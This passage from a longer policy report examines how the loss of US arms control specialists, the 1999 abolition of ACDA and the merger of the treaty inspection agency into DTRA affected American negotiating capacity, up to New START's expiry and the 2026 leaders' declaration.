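New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no treaty limits on American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. DiNanno told the Senate that it was "always destined to expire" because Biden had used the only extension. He also argued that it was a bad treaty for present conditions because it left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and did not cover China, which had built up its arsenal rapidly while the United States and Russia were bound by limits. The day after the treaty expired, The Washington Times (2026) reported his call for a "new architecture" that would include China and Russia's newer weapons.

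DiNanno was right that the treaty could not be extended again, but the United States had other options. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, pointed out in its *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep respecting the treaty's central limits while the two sides worked out a new framework. Trump turned the offer down, and Kimball says the administration did not try to negotiate a successor.

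The administration rejected the treaty on its merits, not for lack of negotiators, and observing the limits informally would have needed very few people. Staffing matters more for any future treaty. Brooks argued in 2020 that New START would be the last treaty of its kind, and he expected any successor to be harder to negotiate because Russia would insist on discussing missile defense and long-range conventional weapons. The inspectors who helped Gottemoeller had learned their work under a treaty still in force, which new inspectors can no longer do.

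### The Iran talks

Critics had a more immediate example in the nuclear talks with Iran in February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*, Iran offered to dilute its uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to the 90 percent used in weapons. The White House wanted Iran to stop enrichment altogether, dismantle its facilities and give up its enriched uranium. The association's analysts thought the offer was not restrictive enough but saw it as an opening bid with some flexibility. An unnamed official told them the two sides never discussed monitoring and verification in detail.

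War followed, and by March more than a dozen current and former officials had told the Associated Press, in a report carried by PBS, that the loss of experienced diplomats was limiting the American response. A former employee counted more than 80 people who had left the bureau for the Near East. The State Department rejected the Associated Press's account of how it had handled evacuations, saying that the reporters had relied on outsiders and former officials who did not know what had happened. In July, *A year after State layoffs, ex-feds say US is paying the price* (Newhouse, 2026) reported similar complaints about the loss of staff.

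The evidence suggests that missing specialists affected the nuclear talks, but it is incomplete. The department had closed the office that led its work on Iran's nuclear program seven months earlier. People from that office could have explained what an offer to dilute uranium was worth and how to check it. But a President can ignore the experts he has, and the disagreement between the two sides was political. Iran would probably have refused to give up all enrichment no matter who negotiated with it. Better preparation might have produced a useful counteroffer if the White House had wanted one.

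Specialists were still needed after the fighting ended. Over the summer, the two governments agreed to begin new nuclear talks and gave themselves 60 days, ending in August, to reach a deal, according to summaries on the Arms Control Association's *Country Resources* page.

### A nuclear dialogue with Russia and China

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, for 80 minutes. The last of the four points in their statement, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), is about nuclear weapons. The leaders repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that they set no timetable and announced no arms control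 talks. Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals.

Kimball called the promise "useful but woefully insufficient". The three countries have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010, but he says it has produced nothing tangible on arms control. In a possible sign of movement, Xi's published remarks did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. Trump said that same morning that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, and that this would be hard for him.

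DiNanno would presumably lead the American side with the merged bureau, which he told senators was responsible for strategic stability dialogues. The bureau could get help from the Defense and Energy Departments and the armed forces, which provided members of Gottemoeller's team and still have nuclear experts. A dialogue about risks is also less demanding than a treaty negotiation, because a handful of officials could discuss hotlines and advance notice of missile launches without drafting inspection rules.

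But they would soon run into the gaps. American and Chinese officials had already met quietly in 2026 to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing, and Bell says the department dismissed its experts on nuclear testing, among other subjects. Brooks advised bringing space and cyber specialists into future nuclear talks. The State Department's specialists in those fields now work mainly in a separate Bureau of Emerging Threats, although it reports to the same under secretary, which should make cooperation easier. In 2025 Rubio also moved to shrink the National Security Council's staff, who settle disputes between agencies over a delegation's instructions.

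The department also has fewer experienced diplomats. The Senior Foreign Service, its highest diplomatic ranks, shrank from about 1,200 people in January 2025 to 725 in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Shrinking of diplomatic ranks has weakened U.S. overseas influence, report says* (2026). These figures cover the whole department, but arms control delegations may need some of these senior diplomats to lead them.

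Rehiring those who left would be the quickest way to fill the gaps. In July 2026, Newhouse described a bill that would let dismissed Foreign Service officers return without retaking the entrance test. The bill would make less difference in arms control, because most of the specialists were civil servants and had never needed to take the test. The department would have to recreate their jobs before it could rehire them.

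## Did losing its own agency weaken US arms control?

ACDA's supporters trace much of this decline to its abolition. In April 2025, as the State Department planned its latest merger, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association argued that without ACDA the United States would not have achieved the Limited Test Ban Treaty or the NPT. He added that the government had been cutting back on such expertise ever since the Cold War. The association's 1999 editorial on the agency's closing made a similar case. Their argument has four premises:

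- ACDA gave presidents advice that other departments would not give.
- That advice changed what the government did.
- Absorption into the State Department took the advice away.
- Nothing replaced it.

If all four are true, the United States has achieved less in arms control since 1999 than it would have with an independent agency. The best evidence of the value of ACDA's advice comes from the 1960s, but whether its loss mattered depends on decisions the government made after 1999.

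### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In the mid-1960s the United States was pursuing both a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and the multilateral force, a fleet of nuclear-armed ships that NATO members would own and crew together. The fleet's American supporters hoped it would give West Germany a part in nuclear defense without giving it bombs of its own. The two policies conflicted because the Soviet Union refused to sign any treaty that allowed the fleet.

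Robert Lambert, a historian at ACDA, described the dispute in a secret study, since declassified, the U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*. Although ACDA was a party to the dispute, Lambert cites memoranda from all sides and records the agency's defeats.

In April 1964 President Johnson decided to press ahead with the fleet. Over the next two months ACDA's director, William Foster, and his deputy, Adrian Fisher, told the Committee of Principals that the treaty could not wait. If India, Israel or Sweden started making nuclear weapons, they argued, West Germany would no longer be content with a share in a fleet. They suggested a treaty that did not mention the fleet and only banned countries without nuclear weapons from making them. They also wanted to stop insisting that China sign. The other Principals rejected their proposals.

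Foster tried again in August, when China was about to test its first bomb. He warned of a world with 10 nuclear powers, and later 20. State Department officials replied that the assurances he wanted to give Moscow about the fleet would harm relations with West Germany, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the timing was wrong. Secretary of State Dean Rusk referred the problem to a new committee.

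In November, after the Chinese test, Rusk asked the Principals whether the United States should continue to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons. He thought it might be desirable in some situations for Japan and India to have their own. He eventually agreed to continue the policy, but his question shows how unsettled it was at the top of the State Department.

ACDA had allies, however. Glenn Seaborg of the Atomic Energy Commission saw no alternative to opposing proliferation, and in December Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara supported "intensified efforts" to negotiate a treaty. In January 1965 an outside panel, the Gilpatric Committee (1965), urged Johnson to make major efforts, including formal agreements among many countries. Johnson kept the report secret and never issued the directive to carry it out, according to the editors' notes in the Office of the Historian's volume on arms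 control for 1964–1968. ACDA was unusual mainly in its persistence in telling the Principals that defending the fleet could prevent the treaty.

### What ACDA's persistence achieved

Foster had a partial success in April 1965. The fleet's founding agreement had been due by the end of 1964, and nobody could now say when it would be ready. Foster warned that the United States might end up with neither a fleet nor a treaty, and the Principals agreed to tell the Soviet Union that they had in mind a treaty that would neither forbid nor permit shared nuclear forces.

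In July, however, the State Department sent its NATO mission a telegram restating the old position. ACDA had asked for a passage saying that the policy was under review, but the European bureau removed it without telling the agency. According to the Office of the Historian, Fisher complained to Rusk that the telegram also listed an ACDA official as co-author without his knowledge. A State Department official replied that if ACDA felt so strongly, it should have gone to the Secretary or the White House. ACDA could make such an appeal because it was independent, but the State Department still controlled the telegrams.

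The policy changed decisively in 1966, and much of the pressure came from outside ACDA. Senator John Pastore and 55 other senators sponsored a resolution supporting a treaty, which the Senate passed unanimously in May. Lambert acknowledges that this was not ACDA's initiative. In June Soviet diplomats hinted that they could accept NATO's existing nuclear arrangements, and Rusk himself drafted a short treaty that would deny other countries "physical access" to nuclear weapons.

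ACDA's expertise was useful at this point. Fisher pointed out that allied troops already transported American nuclear weapons and attached them to their own aircraft, so a ban on physical access would invite the Soviet Union to challenge those arrangements. He proposed a ban on transferring the weapons instead. In late July, on Foster's instructions, he gave the Soviet negotiator a one-sentence version as a personal idea that committed nobody.

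Foster and the Soviet ambassador agreed on a tentative text on 28 September. Others in Washington objected that it restricted the alliance too much, and ACDA lost the argument when Johnson rejected the text. But within about two weeks Fisher and Rusk wrote a new version together. On 18 October Rusk decided to show the Soviet Union language that gave up the shared fleet before he showed it to West Germany. An ACDA official, G. William Moser, called this "the key tactical decision" in a 1967 memorandum published by the National Security Archive.

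The 1968 treaty bans the transfer of nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever". The phrase came from a September 1966 meeting where the Soviet ambassador, Foster and the State Department's legal adviser, Leonard Meeker, were looking for a compromise.

ACDA more clearly influenced another part of the text. In February 1966 Foster noticed that the American draft did not define a nuclear weapon, so a country could test a bomb and call it a device for moving earth. Britain and Canada at first thought it unfair to forbid such devices to countries without nuclear weapons. In August Fisher told the disarmament conference in Geneva that nobody could distinguish these devices from weapons, and the final treaty bans both for those countries. India, which never signed, set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion in 1974.

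These documents are better evidence that ACDA gave distinctive advice than that its advice changed decisions. ACDA lost most of the important arguments for two years. It succeeded once support for the fleet had faded, the Soviet position had softened, and Rusk and Johnson had come to agree with it. By then it had a text ready and negotiators whom the Soviet side knew, which probably brought the treaty sooner and made it better. Kimball's stronger claim, that there would have been no treaty without ACDA, may be true but is hard to support.

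Holum's account of ACDA championing the treaty against the State Department is roughly right for 1964 and 1965, but by 1966 the department was divided. Its European bureau regarded Fisher's draft as a radical departure, while Meeker told Rusk that the draft ruled out nothing the United States was still considering.

### The purge after SALT I

A President could weaken ACDA without abolishing it. Richard Nixon's White House began cutting back the agency after his reelection in November 1972, six months after he signed the SALT I agreements.

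Carter (1973) reported in *The Arms Control Agency*, a news article in *Science*, that the White House had asked all 15 members of ACDA's General Advisory Committee to resign and had forced out many senior staff, including Spurgeon Keeny, the assistant director for science and technology. Gerard Smith resigned as director in January 1973, and a career diplomat took over the SALT II talks. Carter also reported that ACDA's budget fell from $10 million to $6.6 million, and its spending on outside research from $2 million to $500,000. John McCloy, who had designed the agency for Kennedy and now chaired the advisory committee, tried in vain for several weeks to see Nixon, according to a newspaper column that Muskie (1973) entered into the Congressional Record in *Arms Control*. Foster told Carter, "I think they are trying to abolish it, by indirection."

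Foster said he did not know who was behind it. Raymond Garthoff, who lost his own place on the SALT team, later blamed Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who favored strong defenses. In a passage of his memoir quoted on an anonymous blog, *cleaning house* (2010), Garthoff wrote that Nixon had agreed to the changes privately with Jackson in the White House Rose Garden. Garthoff had reason to be bitter, but other evidence fits his account. Jackson said openly that ACDA had a selfish interest in reaching agreements and should not run negotiations. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's official history, Nixon also let Jackson choose the Joint Chiefs' representative at the talks, Lieutenant General Edward Rowny. The next agreement would be a treaty and would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

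The purge left ACDA's legal powers intact, and Carter concluded that Congress could probably do nothing to restore the agency's lead in negotiations if the President was determined to take it away. To show what was at risk, he described how the Pentagon's research agency had tried to play down advances that made a test ban easier to verify by helping to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. ACDA needed its own scientists to notice such attempts, but its budget for outside research was now a quarter of its former size.

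### Directors who doubted arms control

Independence gave ACDA's director a voice in policy, but the President chose the director, and Ronald Reagan's choices weakened the agency's advocacy. His first choice was Rowny, who had opposed SALT II. Rowny recalled in a U.S. Army Corps of Engineers oral history that Senator Charles Percy held up the nomination because he suspected Rowny of wanting to slow arms control down. Percy relented, but three days later Rowny read in *The Washington Post* that the White House had offered the job to Eugene Rostow. Rostow had also campaigned against SALT II.

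Even so, Reagan signed the INF Treaty in 1987, and his successor signed START I and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. The Heritage Foundation used this record to argue for abolishing ACDA, crediting Reagan's military strength with bringing the Soviet Union back to negotiations. Whether or not that explanation is right, the record is a problem for ACDA's defenders, because some of the most productive years for treaties came when the agency had little influence over the main talks.

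The Arms Control Association conceded in 1999 that ACDA's effectiveness had always depended on its leaders and on the President's interest. But it also pointed to work that ACDA led in the 1990s while short of money and senior officials, including the indefinite extension of the NPT and the negotiation of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Both took years and involved many countries. ACDA's influence may have been most valuable in such negotiations, which presidents and secretaries of state seldom run themselves.

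### What absorption changed

The merger had mixed effects on the specialists' influence. In his ADST oral history, Dean Rust recalled that as an ACDA official he might or might not get help when he called a State Department desk officer. After 1999 he was a colleague and had much better access. But he had to choose between working on nuclear export policy and working on treaties, whereas at ACDA he could give an opinion on perhaps 15 topics a week. He and his colleagues also lost their own direct access to the President. Rust said that ACDA's directors had not often used that access to oppose a Secretary of State, though it "could make a difference at times".

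The head of the verification bureau and the under secretary for arms control replaced part of ACDA's independent voice. But President George W. Bush chose Bolton as under secretary, and if ACDA had still existed, Bush could have made Bolton, or someone who thought like him, its director. Keeping the agency therefore might not have changed the decisions of the next few years.

### Four decisions after 1999

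The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on 13 October 1999, six months after ACDA closed. The vote was 48 in favor and 51 against, short of the 67 needed for approval. Most Republicans doubted that the United States could detect very small tests, or that it could keep its warheads reliable without testing. Senator Helms had held the treaty in his committee for two years, and the Senate's leaders then scheduled the vote with less than two weeks' notice.

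A stronger ACDA could have spent those two years briefing senators and might have won over a few, but it would have needed 19 more votes in a chamber that had come to treat the issue as partisan. The Senate had approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, when ACDA was badly weakened, so the agency's strength seems to have mattered less than the bargaining with Helms.

In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected a draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention has no inspections, and negotiators in Geneva had been working since 1995 on rules for declaring and visiting relevant sites. American officials said the protocol would not catch cheaters and would expose biodefense work and companies' trade secrets. ACDA existed for the first four years of these talks, but the departments in Washington still disagreed about inspections when it closed. An independent agency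 might have persuaded Bush to offer a counterproposal instead of abandoning the text, but it probably would not have persuaded him to accept the protocol.

The Moscow Treaty of May 2002 limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed long-range warheads, but only from the end of 2012, and it had no verification rules of its own. George W. Bush had wanted to make the cuts without a treaty, but he agreed to a short one because President Putin wanted something binding. ACDA's staff would surely have asked for inspections, or for the destruction of the warheads taken out of service. But here too the agency would probably have made no difference, because Nixon and the first President Bush had both bypassed it on Russian arms when it was independent, and George W. Bush was less interested in the subject than either of them.

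The nuclear deal with India is the strongest argument for having kept ACDA. In July 2005 Bush promised to open civilian nuclear trade with India, although India had never joined the NPT and had tested nuclear weapons in 1998. India agreed to put its civilian reactors, but not its military ones, under international inspection. In 2006 Congress changed American law to allow the deal, and it gave final approval in 2008.

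The deal set good relations with a friendly country against nonproliferation, the kind of conflict that had divided ACDA and the State Department over the NPT in the 1960s and later over Pakistan. The department's chief negotiator, Nicholas Burns, was the under secretary in charge of the regional bureaus. With ACDA gone, the Secretary of State was responsible for assessing the safeguards in an agreement that the department itself had negotiated.

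ACDA would probably not have stopped the deal. Bush wanted closer ties with India for broad strategic reasons, and Congress supported him by large majorities. But an official with a legal duty to judge the safeguards separately could have given doubtful members of Congress grounds to seek stricter terms, and they might have obtained some, such as a limit on India's production of material for bombs. The Pakistani precedent makes this a reasonable guess.

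### Presidents, senators and Russia

ACDA's record can be compared with that of the presidents it served. The ratings of presidential interest in the table are rough.

| Years | ACDA's position | President's interest | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–1968 | Active and independent | Strong | Limited Test Ban Treaty, NPT |
| 1969–1972 | Led the SALT delegation, but the White House often bypassed it | Strong | SALT I |
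| 1973–1976 | Cut back by the purge | Moderate | No major treaty in force |
| 1977–1980 | Strong again | Strong | SALT II, which the Senate never approved |
| 1981–1988 | Often led by skeptics | Weak, then strong | INF Treaty |
| 1989–1992 | Bypassed in the main talks | Strong | START I, conventional forces treaty |
| 1993–2000 | Starved of money and staff, then closed | Moderate | NPT extension, test ban signed but rejected by the Senate |
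| 2001–2008 | Closed | Weak | Moscow Treaty |
| 2009–2010 | Closed | Strong | New START |

Arms control results have followed the President's interest more closely than ACDA's institutional position. The first President Bush made major agreements while bypassing the agency, and Obama concluded New START without a separate arms control agency. Carter had a strong agency and a strong interest in arms control, but could not get SALT II through the Senate. Even Rust, who preferred an independent ACDA, told ADST that an administration's policies and the director's ability to work with the Secretary of State mattered more.

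The comparison has a weakness, since presidents who care about arms control also tend to strengthen the people who work on it. Koplow thinks ACDA's arguments and information also often nudged leaders who did not value diplomacy. Reagan's change of heart is hard to credit to an agency whose directors often opposed arms control, but a list of treaties would not show smaller influences.

Senate politics explains both the treaties that failed and the damage to the agency. Jackson seems to have prompted the purge of 1973, and his views limited what Nixon could negotiate. Helms forced ACDA's closure and then helped defeat the test ban. If the same senators weakened the agency and blocked the agreements, ACDA and US arms control would decline together even if neither decline caused the other.

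Russia's choices also weakened arms control. Its parliament did not approve START II until 2000, seven years after the signing, and attached conditions that the United States never met, which helped prevent talks on a START III. Russia later broke the INF Treaty and invaded Ukraine, and keeping a separate US arms control agency would not have prevented either.

### Holum's reply

Holum accepts that political appointees have a huge effect "for good or ill", but argues that organizational structure has a slower one. Structure determines how much time senior officials give a subject and at what level its specialists meet other departments and foreign governments. It also affects whether those specialists stay, through their grades and promotions. An administration that does not care about arms control will not notice the loss of these specialists, and they will be gone when a later administration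 does care.

The objection about presidents holds for 2001 to 2008, when Bush's policies would have looked much the same with or without ACDA, so those years are weak evidence of the harm from closing it. The loss mattered in 2009, when Obama wanted a treaty quickly and the government was out of practice at negotiating one. But Gottemoeller did get the treaty, and some of the losses followed the 2005 merger. An independent ACDA would have avoided that merger, but it might still have faced budget cuts or another purge.

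Holum's point about whose views are heard is less convincing as an argument for a separate agency. He gives the example of intelligence analysts at the State and Energy Departments who disagreed with the CIA about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war and turned out to be right. But the State Department's analysts worked in one of its bureaus, so an office inside a department can hold to an unpopular view if its leaders protect it. The analysts' dissent did not change the decision to go to war.

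### Separating the agency from the lull

The lull in interest helped cause the abolition, so the effects of the two are hard to tell apart. Any decline after 1999 could come from the closure, the continuing lack of interest, or both.

The timing suggests, though only weakly, that the lull and the 2005 merger did more harm to the workforce than the 1999 closure did. The State Department's inspector general found in 1992 that ACDA was already losing ground, and in 2004 the successor bureaus had more people than ACDA had when it closed. The clearest losses in the staffing figures came with the 2005 merger. The 1999 closure made that merger possible, however, since a Secretary of State could not have merged the bureaus of an agency outside the department.

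A better test would compare ACDA's successors with arms control offices that went through the same lull without losing their independence or changing departments. Candidates include offices in the Defense and Energy Departments and the disarmament sections of the British and German foreign ministries. If these offices lost specialists at the same rate as ACDA's successors between 1999 and 2009, the lull would be the more likely cause. Nobody appears to have made this comparison.

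The two explanations also predict different kinds of damage. A lack of interest should weaken all arms control, including talks with Russia. The loss of an independent agency should matter most where arms control conflicts with good relations with a friendly government, because the State Department then has a reason to overrule its own specialists. Of the four decisions, only the India deal clearly involved such a conflict, and it is the only one where ACDA would have had a reasonable chance of changing the terms.

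To settle the question for India, historians would need the kind of papers that Lambert had for the NPT. Those papers would show whether the State Department's nonproliferation staff objected in writing, how far up the objection went, and whether Bush saw it. ACDA's absence made little difference if Bush saw an objection and overruled it, but an objection that never got past the Secretary of State would give critics of the abolition an example. The State Department has 30 years by law to publish its record of major foreign policy decisions, so the papers may not appear until 2035 or later.

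## Treaty inspectors inside the Defense Department

The On-Site Inspection Agency went through the same lull as ACDA. It lost its separate status six months before ACDA did, on 1 October 1998, when the Pentagon merged it into the new Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA). But its people stayed in the Defense Department, and the inspectors carried on much as before because treaties in force required their work. Their inspections in Russia stopped only in 2020 and have not resumed.

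### Why ACDA did not get the inspectors

The government considered having ACDA run the treaty inspections. In December 1987, the month Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, a ten-person military task force had to recommend where to put the inspectors. Harahan explains the task force's reasoning in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, a history he finished in 1993 as the inspection agency's historian. The new agency might have to be ready within 90 days. The Defense Department had 3.3 million people and a budget of $293 billion, while ACDA had 188 people and $29 million. If ACDA took the job, the Defense Department would probably have to lend it staff for up to three years. The heads of the armed services were also uneasy about Soviet inspectors on their bases.

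State Department and ACDA officials objected because they wanted a larger role in carrying out the treaty. They won some concessions. ACDA's director chose the inspection agency's second-in-command, and a senior official attached to ACDA represented the United States on the commission that dealt with compliance disputes.

Reagan ordered the agency's creation on 15 January 1988. About 40 people started work on 8 February in a vacant office at Coast Guard headquarters, and the first inspections took place on 1 July.

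### One inspection from notice to report

The INF Treaty opened 130 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia to American inspectors, and 31 American sites to Soviet ones. At the start, inspectors counted the missiles each side had declared. Later they watched the missiles being destroyed and confirmed that closed bases had stopped all missile work. Each side could also make as many as 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years, and could keep up to 30 people at the gates of one factory in the other's country.

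Most American teams had ten members: a chief, a deputy, at least two linguists and up to six specialists. The two governments exchanged official notices through special communications centers in their capitals. Teams collected their equipment in Frankfurt or near Tokyo and flew on an Air Force plane to Moscow or to Ulan-Ude in Siberia, where someone from the American embassy met them.

According to a Soviet description reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the inspectors had up to 24 hours after arrival to tell their hosts which site they wanted to inspect. The hosts then had nine hours to get them there, and the inspection could last another 24 hours.

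At the site, the team compared what it found with the declared number and location of every missile and launcher. It carried standard weighing and measuring equipment. A Navy officer had worked out a procedure for measuring the parts of each type of missile. Negotiators settled even minor items in advance. Under New START, inspectors could bring flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*.

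Measurement mattered most at the Votkinsk factory, which had made the banned SS-20 missile and still made the permitted SS-25. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* explains that the two looked alike, and that inspectors had to ensure no SS-20 left the plant inside a slightly larger SS-25. The inspectors could not enter the factory, so they watched its gates around the clock and patrolled its perimeter.

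The team chief wrote and signed the official report before leaving the site. During an inspection the team was out of direct contact with its superiors, so the chief had to decide alone how the treaty applied to anything unexpected. The agency's first director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, knew there was no time to write comprehensive guidance. He interviewed every chief himself and said he mostly wanted "somebody whose judgment I could trust".

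### Learning the work

Most of the first 20 chiefs had at least 15 years of military service, and they generally spoke Russian. The inspectors took a course taught by treaty negotiators and Soviet specialists, and several of the military linguists completed an intensive Russian course. Then, in the spring of 1988, the agency held mock inspections at all 31 American sites. The people playing the inspectors spoke Russian, dealt only with the escort chief and linguists, and usually inspected the whole site twice.

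Two of Lajoie's colonels wanted to postpone these exercises because some team chiefs were unavailable, but he refused. Lieutenant Colonel Robert Yablonski, one of the escorts, later called the exercises one of the wisest things the agency did, because people made their mistakes before the real inspections began. The exercises taught people who already had the treaty text how to apply it on a working missile base with another team watching.

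Before START I, Congress found that INF inspections were already putting "severe stress" on the available staff, and that new treaties might soon require more people with technical and language skills than the government had.

START I also showed that inspectors can stay ready for years before inspections begin. *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency* (Willford, 1997) describes how the agency prepared during the almost three and a half years before the treaty took effect. By the end of 1994 it had held five rounds of mock inspections, including a large one at a North Dakota air base that officials from the four other treaty states could observe. Inspections began in March 1995, and American teams completed 73 in the first 120 days. The two sides postponed only one, at a site close to the fighting in Chechnya.

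During the wait, the inspectors checked sites under the INF Treaty and, from 1992, under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Some spent part of 1992 distributing food and medicine in the former Soviet Union, because the agency had many Russian speakers.

The table shows how busy the agency was before the merger. The INF figures come from the Federation of American Scientists and the others from Willford.

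| Treaty and period | American inspections | Foreign teams received |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, from July 1988 | 452 | 270 |
| Conventional forces in Europe, July 1992 to November 1996 | more than 273 | more than 70 |
| START I, first 120 days of inspections in 1995 | 73 | 36 |

The On-Site Inspection Agency's staff grew from 241 at the end of 1990 to 517 a year later and more than 840 at the end of 1996, while ACDA was shrinking. The government hired people to carry out the inspections that signed treaties called for.

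### The merger of 1998

Secretary of Defense William Cohen announced the merger in November 1997 as part of a plan to cut and simplify the Pentagon's headquarters. In *Defense Reform Initiative*, Cohen (1997) justified the merger by arguing that no future challenge was greater than weapons of mass destruction and that putting the specialists together would break down barriers between their staffs. The plan also aimed to cut personnel in the department's agencies by 21 percent over five years.

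The merger combined three organizations:

- the On-Site Inspection Agency;
- the Defense Special Weapons Agency, which studied the effects of nuclear and other advanced weapons;
- the Defense Technology Security Administration, which reviewed export licenses.

The new agency also took over a small office for chemical and biological defense and the program that helped former Soviet states dismantle their weapons.

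John Hamre, Cohen's deputy, was the main architect of the merger. According to interviews in the official history, *Creating the Defense Threat Reduction Agency* (Harahan and Bennett, 2002), he was worried about terrorists with chemical or biological weapons, and about what he called a "basic collapse of institutional interest in nuclear weapons" inside the department. His reasons had little to do with inspections. He thought the inspection agency had "by far the most creative and vibrant bureaucratic culture" of the three, but too little technical expertise. He later regretted announcing the merger alongside job cuts, because people assumed it was meant to save money.

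Cohen's report had called the new body the Threat Reduction and Treaty Compliance Agency. The planners dropped "Treaty Compliance" from the name before the agency opened.

DTRA began with 2,110 authorized positions and a budget of $1.9 billion. *Pentagon Launches New Nuke Agency* (Myers, 1998), an Associated Press report from DTRA's first day, said the merger did not look likely to cost any jobs. The new On-Site Inspection Directorate had 763 people, more than any of the other seven directorates, and Harahan and Bennett describe its mission as a "direct continuation" of the old inspection agency's.

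That was about 80 fewer people than the inspection agency had at the end of 1996. But the earlier figure included people who handled budgets, personnel and supplies, and DTRA had shared offices for some of that work, so the difference doesn't show that the department lost inspectors. The inspection work continued, with DTRA's Moscow office assisting more than 100 treaty inspection teams in 1999 and 2000.

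DTRA reorganized itself twice in its first two years. Its leaders dissolved or combined the directorates for force protection, counterproliferation and nuclear support, but left the inspection directorate alone.

### What the treaties protected

Treaty obligations gave the inspectors protection that ACDA's staff lacked. Half of their job was to escort foreign inspectors, and another government decided when those inspectors came. If a Russian team landed in San Francisco and named a missile base, Americans had to get the team there within hours or break a treaty. Even a Secretary of Defense with no interest in arms control therefore needed linguists, escorts and aircraft. A Secretary of State could neglect ACDA's old research without any foreign government complaining.

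The inspectors went through a much milder change than ACDA, though. They stayed in the same department, and their new agency reported to the same under secretary as the old one. Their merger shows that treaty work can survive a reorganization within a department, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when an agency moves into a department with different priorities and career paths, as ACDA did.

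DTRA's specialists in nuclear weapons effects are a better comparison. They belonged to the same department as the inspectors and went through the same merger, but no treaty set their workload. Hamre said that the armed services had already stopped sending their best people to that field, which they saw as a "sunset mission". The number of inspectors had been growing over the same period.

Politics still affected the inspectors' work under the treaties. In January 1995 a 26-member American team set up a monitoring post at a missile factory in Pavlohrad, Ukraine, with more than 140,000 pounds of equipment and supplies. Ukraine argued that the treaty allowed monitoring there only until the end of May. The United States disagreed, but President Clinton conceded in return for periodic inspections, and the post closed after less than five months.

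ACDA also appears to have lost some influence through the merger. ACDA had chosen the inspection agency's first principal deputy, but DTRA's deputy director was an Air Force general, and its senior advisers came from the State Department, the Energy Department and the FBI.

### When the inspections stopped

This protection lasts only as long as the treaties do. The INF Treaty allowed inspections for 13 years, so they ended in 2001. After START I expired, DTRA's inspectors trained for months for New START, which took effect in February 2011 and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. The agency's director, Kenneth Myers, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ready to START Inspections* that they were "ready to go". He expected fewer inspections than before, partly because his staff already knew the Russian systems and partly because New START combined several older types of inspection.

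The two governments suspended inspections in the spring of 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic. In October 2021, *The last levee* (Conrad, 2021), an Air Force article about DTRA's office in California, described how the inspectors kept in practice. Colonel William McNicol, who was in charge of New START inspections, said his teams held regular exercises so they would know what to look for and where. The agency also kept certified interpreters on staff and exchanged 2,000 to 3,000 messages a year with its Russian counterparts.

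The pandemic had already kept American inspectors out of Russian bases for about two years when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Some later accounts leave this out, and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington research group, dates the halt to the invasion. Russia refused to let the inspectors return in 2022, then suspended the treaty in 2023 and stopped exchanging data as well. "We just basically get nothing now," Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official, told The Washington Times (2026) on the day before the treaty expired.

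*No Extension of the New START Treaty* (Schneider, 2026) points out that Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's limits included no verification, so it would not have sent the inspectors back to work. In February, the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next* (2026) noted that no talks on new limits were under way. The dialogue that Trump, Putin and Xi promised in November makes no provision for inspections.

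The wait has now lasted more than six and a half years, almost twice as long as the one before START I. In the early 1990s the inspectors were visiting Soviet and Russian sites under other treaties, and they had a signed agreement to prepare for. Today they have no Russian sites to visit and no signed agreement to prepare for. The Chemical Weapons Convention is still in force, but escorting international inspectors around American chemical sites does little to prepare American inspectors to count warheads on Russian missiles.

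McNicol's exercises show that DTRA was still training its teams 18 months into the halt, when both governments expected inspections to resume. His account predates Russia's suspension of the treaty, so it doesn't show whether the exercises continued after the suspension or after the treaty expired. A commander has less reason to pay for them without a treaty to prepare for. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* lists cuts in government funding, including at the State Department, among the obstacles to any new agreement.

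Exercises can preserve the American side of the work. Teams can rehearse on American bases, as they did in 1988, and interpreters can keep up their technical Russian. But exercises cannot teach them how a particular Russian base is laid out or how its officers behave in a dispute. Military officers usually change posts every few years, so many of those who inspected Russian bases before 2020 have probably moved on or retired. Without them, the people playing the Russians in an exercise have less experience to draw on.

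A future treaty might need fewer inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes replacing visits with "cooperative technical means", in which governments help each other check their forces from a distance. But if a treaty does require visits, the government will want to find the people who last made them. A database would be a cheap way to do this. Before START I, Congress called for the inspection agency to keep one of people with the right technical and language skills. An up-to-date list would be most useful in the next few years, while many of the last New START inspectors are still young enough to train their successors.

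## Fogbank and the loss of nuclear weapons manufacturing knowledge

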